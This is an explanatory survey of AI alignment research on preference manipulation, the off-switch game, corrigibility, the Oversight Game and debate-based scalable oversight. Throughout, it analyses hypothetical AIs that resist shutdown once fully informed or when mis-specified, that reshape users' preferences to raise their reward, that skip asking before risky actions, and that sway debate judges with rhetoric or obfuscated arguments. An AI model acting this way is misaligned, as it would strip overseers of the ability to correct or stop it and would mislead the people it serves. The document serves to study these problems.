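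Warning people that an AI may be biased doesn't seem to help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a flattering assistant about a conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the assistant might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced their trust in the assistant, but it didn't reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Such a warning is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the AI's opinion out of the questions it asks a patient.

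### Whether visible reasoning makes people defer

Many AI models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and some products show users these steps or a summary. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that seeing the steps makes a model look like a thinker, even though they may not reflect how it reached its answer. They don't claim that visible reasoning necessarily makes people defer. People know that other people can think, but wouldn't ask most of them to calculate a drug dose. In their view, people defer when they also believe the thinker knows better than they do.

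This argument is conceptual, but a small experiment offers some support. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia moral dilemmas. Some first heard answers that went against common moral norms, either from a group of people or from what they believed was an AI. On an index where lower scores mean more conformity, people who heard only the AI's answers averaged 1.56. People who also heard a sentence or two of justification from the AI averaged 1.23, close to the 1.12 average for people who heard the human group.

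People ought to respond to reasons, so it isn't automatically a bad sign if they conform more to an AI's answer when it gives reasons. But they might be responding only to the fact that the AI gave reasons, and not to their content. An experimenter could test this by giving one group relevant reasons and another group irrelevant ones that sound equally learned. If both groups shifted equally toward the AI's answer, the content probably wasn't what persuaded them.

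Lack and colleagues conclude that designers should actively discourage asking models to give users reasons. That goes too far for value questions, because a bare verdict gives people no moral understanding. It would be better to show the model's reasons after the person has answered.

### When changing a person scores higher than serving them

An AI may influence people without anyone intending it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen when training rewards an AI for satisfying preferences it can also change. In the paper's model, preferences depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can alter, whereas standard methods score every action by one fixed set of preferences.

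In their example, Bob in his natural state would hate to see conspiracy theories, so showing him some scores −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later showing +100. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories at each of *n* steps, the total is −100 + 100(*n* − 1) = 100(*n* − 2). If leaving Bob alone scores 0, then from three steps onwards, changing him scores higher than respecting his original wishes.

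The result depends on which Bob does the scoring. Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Whose preferences score every step | Leave Bob alone | Convert Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the time of each step | 0 | 800 |
| Bob's at the start | 0 | −1,000 |
| Bob's at the end | 0 | 1,000 |

Judging the AI by Bob's final preferences gives it the strongest incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people usually judge an answer after reading it. If flattery in the answer wins them over, the AI is rewarded for it.

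Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but it can keep other people stuck in false beliefs. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would score highest by drawing him back to the conspiracy theory whenever he began to doubt it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems aligned with people's past preferences will become less suitable as people and societies change.

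Making the AI plan only one step ahead would remove its incentive to convert Bob, because the first step reduces its reward by 100. But it wouldn't stop clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either permits influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing. The most careful objective only allows behaviour that every possible resulting version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI, which means the AI has to leave Bob alone.

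The example shows that such an incentive can exist, but not that any particular assistant acts on it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current training methods may reward models for manipulating users. Evidence about how persuasive they can become is mixed. Some studies found that tailoring messages to the individual raised persuasiveness by about three percentage points, while others found little or no effect.

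The same numbers could describe a good influence. Suppose an AI encourages the woman to do her physiotherapy, and she hates the first week but is glad of every week after that. Changing her would again score −100 and then +100 a week. Most of us would approve of this influence, so we can't tell from the scores alone which influence is acceptable.

### Telling persuasion from distortion

Secrecy is one possible dividing line between manipulation and acceptable influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. This would cover an assistant that recommends surgery because the hospital earns more from it. It would also cover what *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve people's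 wishes while shaping those wishes for its own ends. But flattery can mislead people even without a hidden objective.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes another approach, limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. Such limits could help against a recommender system that gradually shortens people's attention spans. But they fit medical decisions badly, because a patient who learns that an operation could paralyse her may rightly change her mind in a minute.

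How an AI influences a person's answer seems to matter more than how much it does. An AI persuades legitimately when it openly offers true and relevant considerations, including those against its own view, and the person is free to reject them. It distorts the person's answer when they change it because of flattery, pressure, missing facts or the order of the options.

Some cases remain disputed. A video of a former patient crying with relief is true and relevant, but it may move the woman more than one patient's experience should. Somebody also has to choose which of a dozen risks she hears about first, and no order is neutral. Asking her later whether she approves of the change in her views won't resolve these cases, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would also approve of the change in his views.

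### A protocol for asking

Designers don't have to settle those disputes before they can protect people's answers. For a serious decision, they can use this procedure:

1. Give the person the facts, then record their answer and reasons in their own words before the AI shows its recommendation or reasoning. Ask whether they have already discussed the decision with an AI.
2. Vary the wording and order, as with any stated preference. One version might say that 90 in 100 patients have no complications, and another that 10 in 100 do.
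3. Have a separate system ask the questions. It shouldn't know what the first system recommends, and its training shouldn't reward it when people agree or leave happy.
4. Show the recommendation along with the best case against it, and record the person's answer again.
5. Ask again after a delay, through the separate system, and compare the new answer with the first one.
6. If the answer has changed, ask why. If the person can point to a fact or reason they hadn't considered, and still finds it convincing after hearing the other side, the new answer should normally stand. Otherwise, treat them as undecided and give them more time.

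The separate system shouldn't be another copy of the same model, since it may favor the same answers. A fixed questionnaire or a nurse may be better. In an experiment with 520 people, Cheng, Lam and colleagues found that participants handed over their judgment in 20.0% of messages to an AI, but in only 11.1% of messages to a partner they believed was human. That partner was also an AI, but it replied in a different style, which may explain part of the gap. Still, people may do more of their own thinking when they believe a person is asking.

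A delay helps catch passing moods, but it may not undo an AI's influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. The shifts were larger two weeks later than right after the conversations, while a control chatbot produced none. Participants were unaware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An answer that stays the same for two weeks after a recommendation may therefore still reflect the AI's influence, which is why the record from before the recommendation matters. The person should see that record in its original wording, because people often defend choices they never made.

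AI may have influenced even the first answer, for example if the woman asked ChatGPT about the operation the night before. Her answer would still be valid, as it would be if she had talked to her sister, but it couldn't serve as a record of what she thought before any AI advised her.

The full procedure is worth the effort when a decision is hard to reverse or when developers will use the answers to train an AI, but it would be far too much for choosing a film.

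### Measuring the shift

A hospital can also test whether its AI influences patients' answers in general. Suppose it randomly assigns 200 patients to two groups of 100. One group answers without seeing the AI's recommendation, and 52% choose the operation. The other group first sees the AI recommend it, and 68% choose it, a difference of 16 percentage points.

Some of that difference could be chance. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

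√(0.52 × 0.48/100 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 points. The shift is more than twice that, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 29 points. So the recommendation probably did move answers, but the hospital can't tell whether the effect is small or very large. Smaller shifts need much larger groups. For a 5-point shift to be twice its standard error, the hospital would need about 800 patients in each group.

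The recommendation may have contained useful facts, so the shift alone doesn't show distortion. A third group could see the same facts without the recommendation. If 66% of them chose the operation, the facts would explain most of the shift. If only 53% did, the recommendation itself would be the likely cause.

A fourth group could see the AI recommend against the operation, with an equally polished argument. These patients should answer about an imagined case, since nobody should give real patients bad advice to test a system. If 36% of this group chose the operation, compared with 68% of those who saw a recommendation for it, many people would be choosing whatever the AI recommended. In that case, the hospital shouldn't treat answers given after a recommendation as evidence of what patients want, and developers shouldn't train on them.

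These comparisons can't identify which patients the AI swayed. Of the 68 who chose the operation after the recommendation, about 52 would probably have chosen it anyway. A net shift of 16 could also consist of 20 people moving towards the operation and 4 moving away. To find out whether the AI swayed the woman, her surgeon needs the answer she gave before she saw the recommendation.

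## When an AI gains by deferring to people about their goals

Recording the woman's uninfluenced answer protects her only if the AI waits for it and then acts on it. A hospital can make waiting a rule, but an AI that expects to do better by acting has a reason to look for ways around it. Some researchers have therefore tried to design systems that defer because doing so serves their own goal. In these researchers' models, the AI aims to give people what they want, and people know something about what they want that the AI doesn't.

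### A goal that only the person can see

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers what they were trying to achieve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a game played by a human and a robot. They share a reward function, which depends on a parameter, θ, that describes what the human wants. The human sees θ at the start, and it never changes. The robot starts with a range of guesses about θ and updates them as it watches the human. If it learns that the human wants coffee, it tries to get the human some rather than starting to want coffee itself.

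Because the players share a score, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

If θ is 0.49, the human very slightly prefers staples. A human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, use the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, they are worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the human is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each loses the human 0.02 at first but adds 4.1 to the value of what the robot makes.

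An AI may learn much less from people who act as if it weren't there. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that such behaviour can leave the AI well short of certainty about their goals. For example, a single action might be best under one goal, while that action and one other tie for best under a second goal. If the AI thinks the two goals equally likely, seeing the person take the action that is best under both raises its confidence in the first goal only to two thirds, even if the person never makes mistakes. Because the AI is still unsure, it has a reason to ask the person about their goal.

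### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduced the problem to one decision by a robot. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, propose the action and wait so that the human can switch it off, or switch itself off.

Suppose a slot for the woman's operation opens tomorrow. The AI that manages her appointments can accept it, ask her and do as she says, or do nothing. Accepting is worth +10 to her with probability *p* and −10 otherwise. She judges wrongly with probability *e*, perhaps because she is half asleep when the message arrives.

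- Acting yields 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which equals 10(2*p* − 1).
- Deferring yields +10 when accepting is right and she says yes, and −10 when it is wrong and she says yes anyway. That comes to 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, or 10(*p* − *e*).
- Doing nothing yields 0.

If an AI believes with probability *p* that an action would serve a person's goals, and she misjudges such actions with probability *e*, then deferring to her beats doing nothing when *p* is above *e*, and beats acting without asking when *p* is below 1 − *e*. For example, if she is wrong 5% of the time, the AI should stop asking once it is more than 95% sure that the action would serve her goals.

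| How sure the AI is that accepting is right | Expected value of acting | Expected value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

The AI's chance of being wrong is 1 − *p*. If the stakes are equal, it gains by deferring to a person only while that chance is higher than hers. If her authority rests on information alone, she therefore loses it once the AI is less likely to be wrong than she is.

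If the person never erred, the AI could never lose by deferring to her, however confident it was, because she would reject its proposals only when they were bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any range of possible values. They also prove that an AI with no doubt should defer only to a perfectly rational person. As an example of someone far from perfect, they describe a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

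When the AI's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to defer is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

where *s* is how steeply the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, on average, and *c* is their chance of overruling the AI's best guess. More doubt strengthens the incentive, and a person whose approval barely tracks the value weakens it. Designers can't simply give the AI as much doubt as possible, though. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the AI was most useful when its doubt matched the evidence, and exaggerated doubt made it defer more but achieve less.

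### How stakes and repeated answers change the threshold

The 95% threshold holds only because the woman loses as much from a wrong acceptance as she gains from a right one. If a wrong acceptance lost her 100 instead of 10, an AI that is 99% sure should still defer to her, since deferring yields about 9.4 on average and acting yields 8.9.

The stakes can also favour acting without asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that might book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to an Alice who never errs is worth 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by not asking, even though the booking has a 10% chance of being bad for her. This is because mistakenly refusing a good booking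 loses her 45 on average, while a bad booking loses her only 5.

Neth also distinguishes deferring to a person from hearing their answer and then deciding. Hearing the answer can't hurt an AI that updates properly, but it may not change what the AI does. If the appointments AI is 99% sure that accepting the slot is right, and the woman, who is wrong 5% of the time, says no, its confidence falls only to about 84% and it would still accept the slot. So an AI asking for people's views is weak evidence that they can stop it.

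People can sometimes make deferring worthwhile for the AI again by answering more carefully. If a person answers three times with independent errors and the majority answer counts, their error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%. An AI that is 99% sure then gains very slightly by deferring (9.83 against 9.80). Any real burden from asking three times would cancel that gain, and an AI that was 99.9% sure would still do better by not deferring.

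### An AI that has learned everything it can

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that an AI unsure of people's goals would do better to avoid being switched off, learn what they want, and then pursue it without them. Because it can foresee that it will eventually have learned all it can, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It guesses blue, and people try to shut it down, pointing out that it may be wrong. The AI asks what colour they like, hears "red", kills everyone and makes red paperclips. It needed people only until they gave it the information it lacked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a related limit in their model, where the robot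 can learn about the goal only from whether a person presses its off switch. If it had other sources of information, they wrote, a robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on these games, replies that the paperclip AI is absurd only because its designers ruled out every goal except coloured paperclips. An AI that started with a wide range of possible goals would act cautiously and keep asking. He adds that if "keep observing" is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody should mind the AI doing it, and if it isn't, the AI has the usual reason to ask first.

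Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops asking, even if it is still uncertain, once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering. It then acts on its best average guess. If that guess is far from what people value, they can't correct it.

Russell also argues that a goal 0.1% different from people's true goal would still give them at least 99.9% of the benefit. That follows if the 0.1% measures how much benefit people lose, but a goal can look almost right and still leave out something that matters enormously. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides seem to disagree about whether the AI could be wrong about people's goals in a way that nothing could correct. Russell's reply is a good argument for starting the AI with a broad range of possible goals, but designers would have to know that the range included people's true goal.

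### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming mistake could produce an error that people can't correct. In Carey's game, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 to people half the time and −50 the other half. Only the people know which value applies. In 10% of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so an outcome worth −50 to people looks like +54 to the AI.

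The faulty AI thinks the risky action is better whatever people want, so nothing they tell it changes what it does. The disaster happens 5% of the time (10% × 50%) and lowers the average result by 2.5. Since people can never gain more than 2, they lose on average whatever they do. A shutdown button doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it, because shutting down is worth 0 and the AI expects 54 if it keeps going.

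If programmers instead make shutdown automatic, people can order the safe action and then press the button. A working AI takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty one ignores the order, but the button stops it before it does harm, so the average payoff is 0.9. This protection fails if the AI can find a way to avoid the button.

Carey tries two ways to remove an AI's incentive to avoid its shutdown button. A large reward for shutting down makes the AI shut down even when it works properly, which makes it useless. A reward equal to what the AI would have received by continuing works if avoiding the button leaves the AI worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the AI even slightly better off. Carey recommends a small shutdown module with code that people can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove the module even when much of its other programming is wrong. Neither reward scheme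 reliably achieves this.

### Whether anything else keeps an AI deferring

One reply to the objection is that people's goals change, so information about them becomes outdated. If the woman has a 2% chance each month of switching between wanting the operation and not wanting it, an AI that is 99% sure in March and learns nothing more will be about 93% sure in June. That is below the 95% threshold, so it gains by asking again. This reply holds only while the AI can't predict when she will change her mind. An AI that could influence her preferences might instead gain by keeping them fixed.

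The reply is stronger if she hasn't decided yet. Her answer then largely settles whether accepting is right, so she can hardly get it wrong, and *e* falls towards zero. No forecast can be more reliable than she is in that case, but the AI may gain little by waiting for her. Deferring gains it 10(1 − *p* − *e*) more than acting, which is only 0.1 when *p* is 0.99 and *e* is zero. If the delay or annoyance of asking outweighs that gain, the AI does better by going ahead.

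Another reply is that an AI's model may be wrong without its knowing. An AI that is 99% sure might be right only 90% of the time. It would expect 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, when the true expected values are 8.0 and 8.5. This gives people a good reason to keep control, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to let them, because the AI acts on its own estimates. A hospital could measure the AI's actual accuracy and correct its confidence. That would help with mistakes that show up in a record, such as bookings that patients later cancel, but not with a mistake that first appears in a situation nobody has tested.

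The right to decide gives people a more durable claim to deference, since it doesn't depend on their knowing more than the AI. The off-switch game leaves this right out because it scores only the woman's outcome, not whether anyone asked her. A designer could add a penalty for acting without permission. With her error rate at 5%, any penalty above 0.5 would make even a completely certain AI wait. But if the stakes rise from 10 to 1,000, the penalty has to be above 50, and an AI that expects a large enough benefit will act despite the penalty.

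*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this trade-off by giving deference its own priority instead of deriving it from the AI's uncertainty. It proves that, for a single decision, the best policy for such an AI is to obey shutdown commands and keep its off switch working. It also proves that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, is independent of whether the AI is beneficial, so an AI that always stops when told to may still do no good before it is stopped.

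A built-in priority therefore answers Yudkowsky's objection in theory, because even a fully informed AI with this priority would still defer. But it gives up the original hope that deference would follow from wanting to help. People would have to train this priority into the AI and check that the training had worked. This is hard because, as Neth notes, nothing in the design of current AI models obviously corresponds to decision rules like these.

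### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies when a person with limited time should step in, without assuming that the AI is unsure what people want. A trained agent, which is left unchanged, proposes each action. A control layer around it then chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human chooses at the same moment to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees. This models settings where forcing the AI to stop would be impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask.

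The main guarantee is that if the AI does better by going ahead than by asking in some situation, the human does no worse. It rests on two assumptions:

- **A shared potential.** When either player changes strategy, their own score changes by exactly as much as a single quantity that both players' scores contain.
- **No benefit from being asked.** The rest of the human's score doesn't fall when the AI goes ahead instead of asking.

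The proof is that if going ahead raises the AI's score, it raises the shared quantity by the same amount and doesn't lower the rest of the human's score, so the human's total score can't fall. The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the two players identical rewards, as the main experiments do. The guarantee is then true by definition, and its value to people depends on whether the reward measures what they care about.

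Here the reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if some pair of strategies is completely safe, then one such pair needs the least oversight, and neither player alone could reduce oversight further without risking safety. The AI may still do worse at its original task. If each correction lowers future reward by up to 0.1, their bound allows a total loss of 10 at their discount rate, equal to the reward for reaching the goal in their first experiment.

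In that experiment, an agent had learned efficient routes across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated human knew which moves avoided lava but not where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and the human stepped in on about 28% of moves. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe move and 0.2 for asking and overseeing together so, ignoring later moves, oversight was worthwhile when the risk of an unsafe move was above 0.4%.

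The second experiment used 144 office and household tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks held back for testing, the AI asked the human at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. A language model played the human, so the experiment shows that two models can learn to coordinate but doesn't test whether a tired person would oversee at the right moments. The researchers labelled the risky steps in advance, and the guarantees cover only the dangers that somebody has specified.

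The objection about a fully informed AI also applies here in another form. The control layer can only go ahead or ask, so only the human can fix a bad plan. If the control layer could replace the plan with a safe one itself, asking would just lower its payoff by 0.1. The AI would then have no reason to ask, though the guarantee would still hold.

### When the AI knows something the person doesn't

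These models mostly assume that the person understands what the AI is proposing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown makes sense if the person would switch the AI off only because they don't know something it knows. More communication never makes the pair worse off, but limited communication can make the AI defer less.

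Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows that missing information can also make the person trust the AI too much. A warehouse robot plans to grab an item from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged, but the operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of damage. The operator therefore expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would approve it. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and wouldn't change the operator's decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack will probably fall.

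The operator could have prevented this by treating the question as a warning. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop the plan as soon as the robot asks. The robot doesn't know whether this operator would mind the damage, but even if it puts the chance at only 50%, the arrangement gives the pair 96 more on average than never asking would.

An AI that asks the woman to confirm every appointment loses this signal, because she will learn to tap "yes" without reading. It should ask only when her answer could change what happens. If it has found a problem with tomorrow's slot, such as a surgeon who has rarely done her operation, it should tell her before asking whether she wants the slot.

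## Assigning questions to people and machines in oversight

An AI that plans treatment for thousands of patients will produce far more reasoning than a hospital's staff can read, so someone has to choose which questions people answer. Researchers on scalable oversight have mostly tried to keep those questions few and small and leave the rest to debate between machines. This saves a lot of human time, but the entire result then depends on a few human answers.

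### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge:

1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.
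5. One system's win is the other's loss, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska. The other, Bob, proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't need a full list of destinations, because a system that proposed a poor one would lose to an opponent that named a better one.

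Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a million, and Bob thinks the total is wrong. Alice must then give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong, so Bob picks a wrong half and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

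Irving and colleagues base debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two competing debaters chose them. The team was less sure about human judges, who may cling to what they already believe. They also thought someone could easily accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

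The holiday debate mixes two kinds of question. How long a passport takes is a matter of fact, and Bob can expose a false claim about it. But machines can't settle by argument whether warm beaches beat glaciers without the traveller's answer, because that choice is the traveller's. Irving and colleagues would also let a system win by showing that the options are too different to compare, which suits choices between options on a par.

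### Human judgment as an oracle

Later versions of debate reduce the judge's work much further. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step. One system writes out its whole argument, the other disputes a step in it, and people judge only that step. The number of human answers therefore stays the same however long the argument is.

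The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that reading 23 bits is enough to check a computation of about a million simple logical steps. Twenty of those bits locate the disputed step, and the other three give its claimed result and its two inputs.

The 2023 paper has a second version for questions that people answer differently. In its example, a system reviewing research on caffeine claims that three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If its opponent objects, human raters judge the study, and the system wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of human answers needed grows with the square of *K*, which measures how much the final verdict changes with small changes in people's answers.

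That number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Even when *K* is 1, the published protocol has to estimate what share of people agree, with an error of at most a sixth of a percentage point, and that takes roughly 20 million answers. A practical version would have to accept much rougher estimates.

Debate has another weakness, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test showing that a factor exists, but finding it could take longer than either system has. Alice wins because Bob can't identify which of her claims about the ranges is false.

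*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. He estimates the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true, and she has to pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If her argument is false but neither of them can find the flaw, she can't reliably fault his estimates, and the argument fails. A person judges only the claim left at the end. The method requires Alice to find an argument whose conclusion isn't changed by small errors in its parts. Three of the researchers later found a mistake in the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

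*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) turns that requirement into a simpler rule. Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 studies support a treatment, and lists 66 that do. If her claim is false, at most 49 studies support the treatment, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob then has a better than one in four chance of finding an error by checking one at random. But if she lists only 50, a single error would reverse the majority, and he would have to check them all. Under the new rule, Bob wins by showing that her argument is this fragile.

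Debate greatly reduces the number of human answers needed when arguments have several layers. If each claim about a study rests on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 claims at the lowest level. If Alice is lying, each run of the debate still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false one, so 293 runs, with one human answer each, would expose her at least 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better.

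| Version of debate | Human answers needed | What it assumes about them |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One verdict per debate | The judge can recognise the better argument |
| 2023, fixed answers | A constant number, however long the argument | People always give the right answer |
| 2023, varying answers | A number that grows with *K*² | The share of people who agree is itself the right answer |
| 2025 | One per debate | People judge the last claim correctly |
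| October 2026 | One per run, with more runs for deeper arguments | People judge the last claim correctly |

### When the human answers are wrong

These savings disappear quickly if people make mistakes. Suppose that Alice is honest, that she loses the debate if a single claim is rejected, and that people wrongly reject 1% of true claims. She would get through all 293 runs without a rejection only about 5% of the time. Asking three people about each claim and taking the majority answer would raise that to about 92%, but only if their errors were independent.

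People's errors often aren't independent, because the same rhetoric can mislead many of them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one AI debate about the culprit in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others, so the shift favoured rhetoric rather than truth.

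A real debate might do better, because the researchers kept only debates that had swayed at least one AI judge and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose the tactic. But AI debaters could learn tactics that work better than the ones tested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 comparison of oversight methods in four games. Debate did best for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

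*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that formal analyses of debate treat human judgments as defining what is correct. This is only a convenient simplification for many questions, such as whether a study's method is sound, because the answer doesn't depend on what raters say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle answers some questions wrongly. A database or proof checker would often be a better oracle for facts than a person.

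The simplification is much closer to the truth when the final question is what someone wants, but the question has to go to the right person. If three quarters of raters would accept a 2% risk of nerve damage for a good chance of less pain, we still know little about whether the woman with back pain would. She also might not be asked, because in the 2023 design people answer questions only during training. Once the system is in use, its answer stands unless the opposing system finds a flaw, and both systems rely on predictions of what people would say. A hospital that used debate to choose treatments would have to add a rule that questions about what she wants go to her.

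### What people add when the AI is more accurate

Fact-checking shows what people can contribute on questions where the machine is usually better. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared recruits from an online panel with an AI rater, using 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written for real users. Specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as the reference answer. The AI rater was a tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that searched the web. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between its valid verdicts as a measure of its confidence.

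| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| The majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people taking the 280 sentences on which it was least confident | 89.3% |
| The same, with people who also saw the AI's evidence but not its verdict | 91.3% |

On those 280 sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while people's majority answer was right 71.3% of the time. Giving the sentences to people therefore produced about 30 more correct answers. When people saw the evidence, their majority answer was right 84.5% of the time, which added about 37 more.

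In a separate round, the researchers gave different groups of people nine kinds of help. On the 280 difficult sentences, individuals were right 67.3% of the time without help. Search results and quotations from web pages raised that to 73.3%, and no other kind of help made a significant difference overall.

The quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and made no significant difference when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. This is over-reliance, or following an AI's answer when one's own would have been better.

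One group of raters read two AI-written arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate. They were right 64.9% of the time, no better than people without help. This was a weak test of debate, since the AI had not been trained to argue both sides and the raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest condition.

Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference when the researchers returned to the same pool of people. Unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and the combined system now reached 90.3% with unaided people taking the 280 difficult sentences. Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

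Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could take part in that round. The researchers also chose the cut-off for "least confident" using the same sentences they reported results on, which probably inflates the combined system's results a little.

A better model could remove people's advantage. If a new AI were right on 75% of the 280 sentences while people's majority answer stayed at 71.3%, giving those sentences to people would lose about ten correct answers. The AI in the study was already old by late 2026, so only a new test could show whether people would still help a current model on this task.

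### Whether people are right about preferences by definition

Jain and colleagues give several reasons for expecting people to stay involved as AI improves. One is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI on questions about human preferences. If that is right, no new model could remove this advantage, unlike the one on the 280 sentences.

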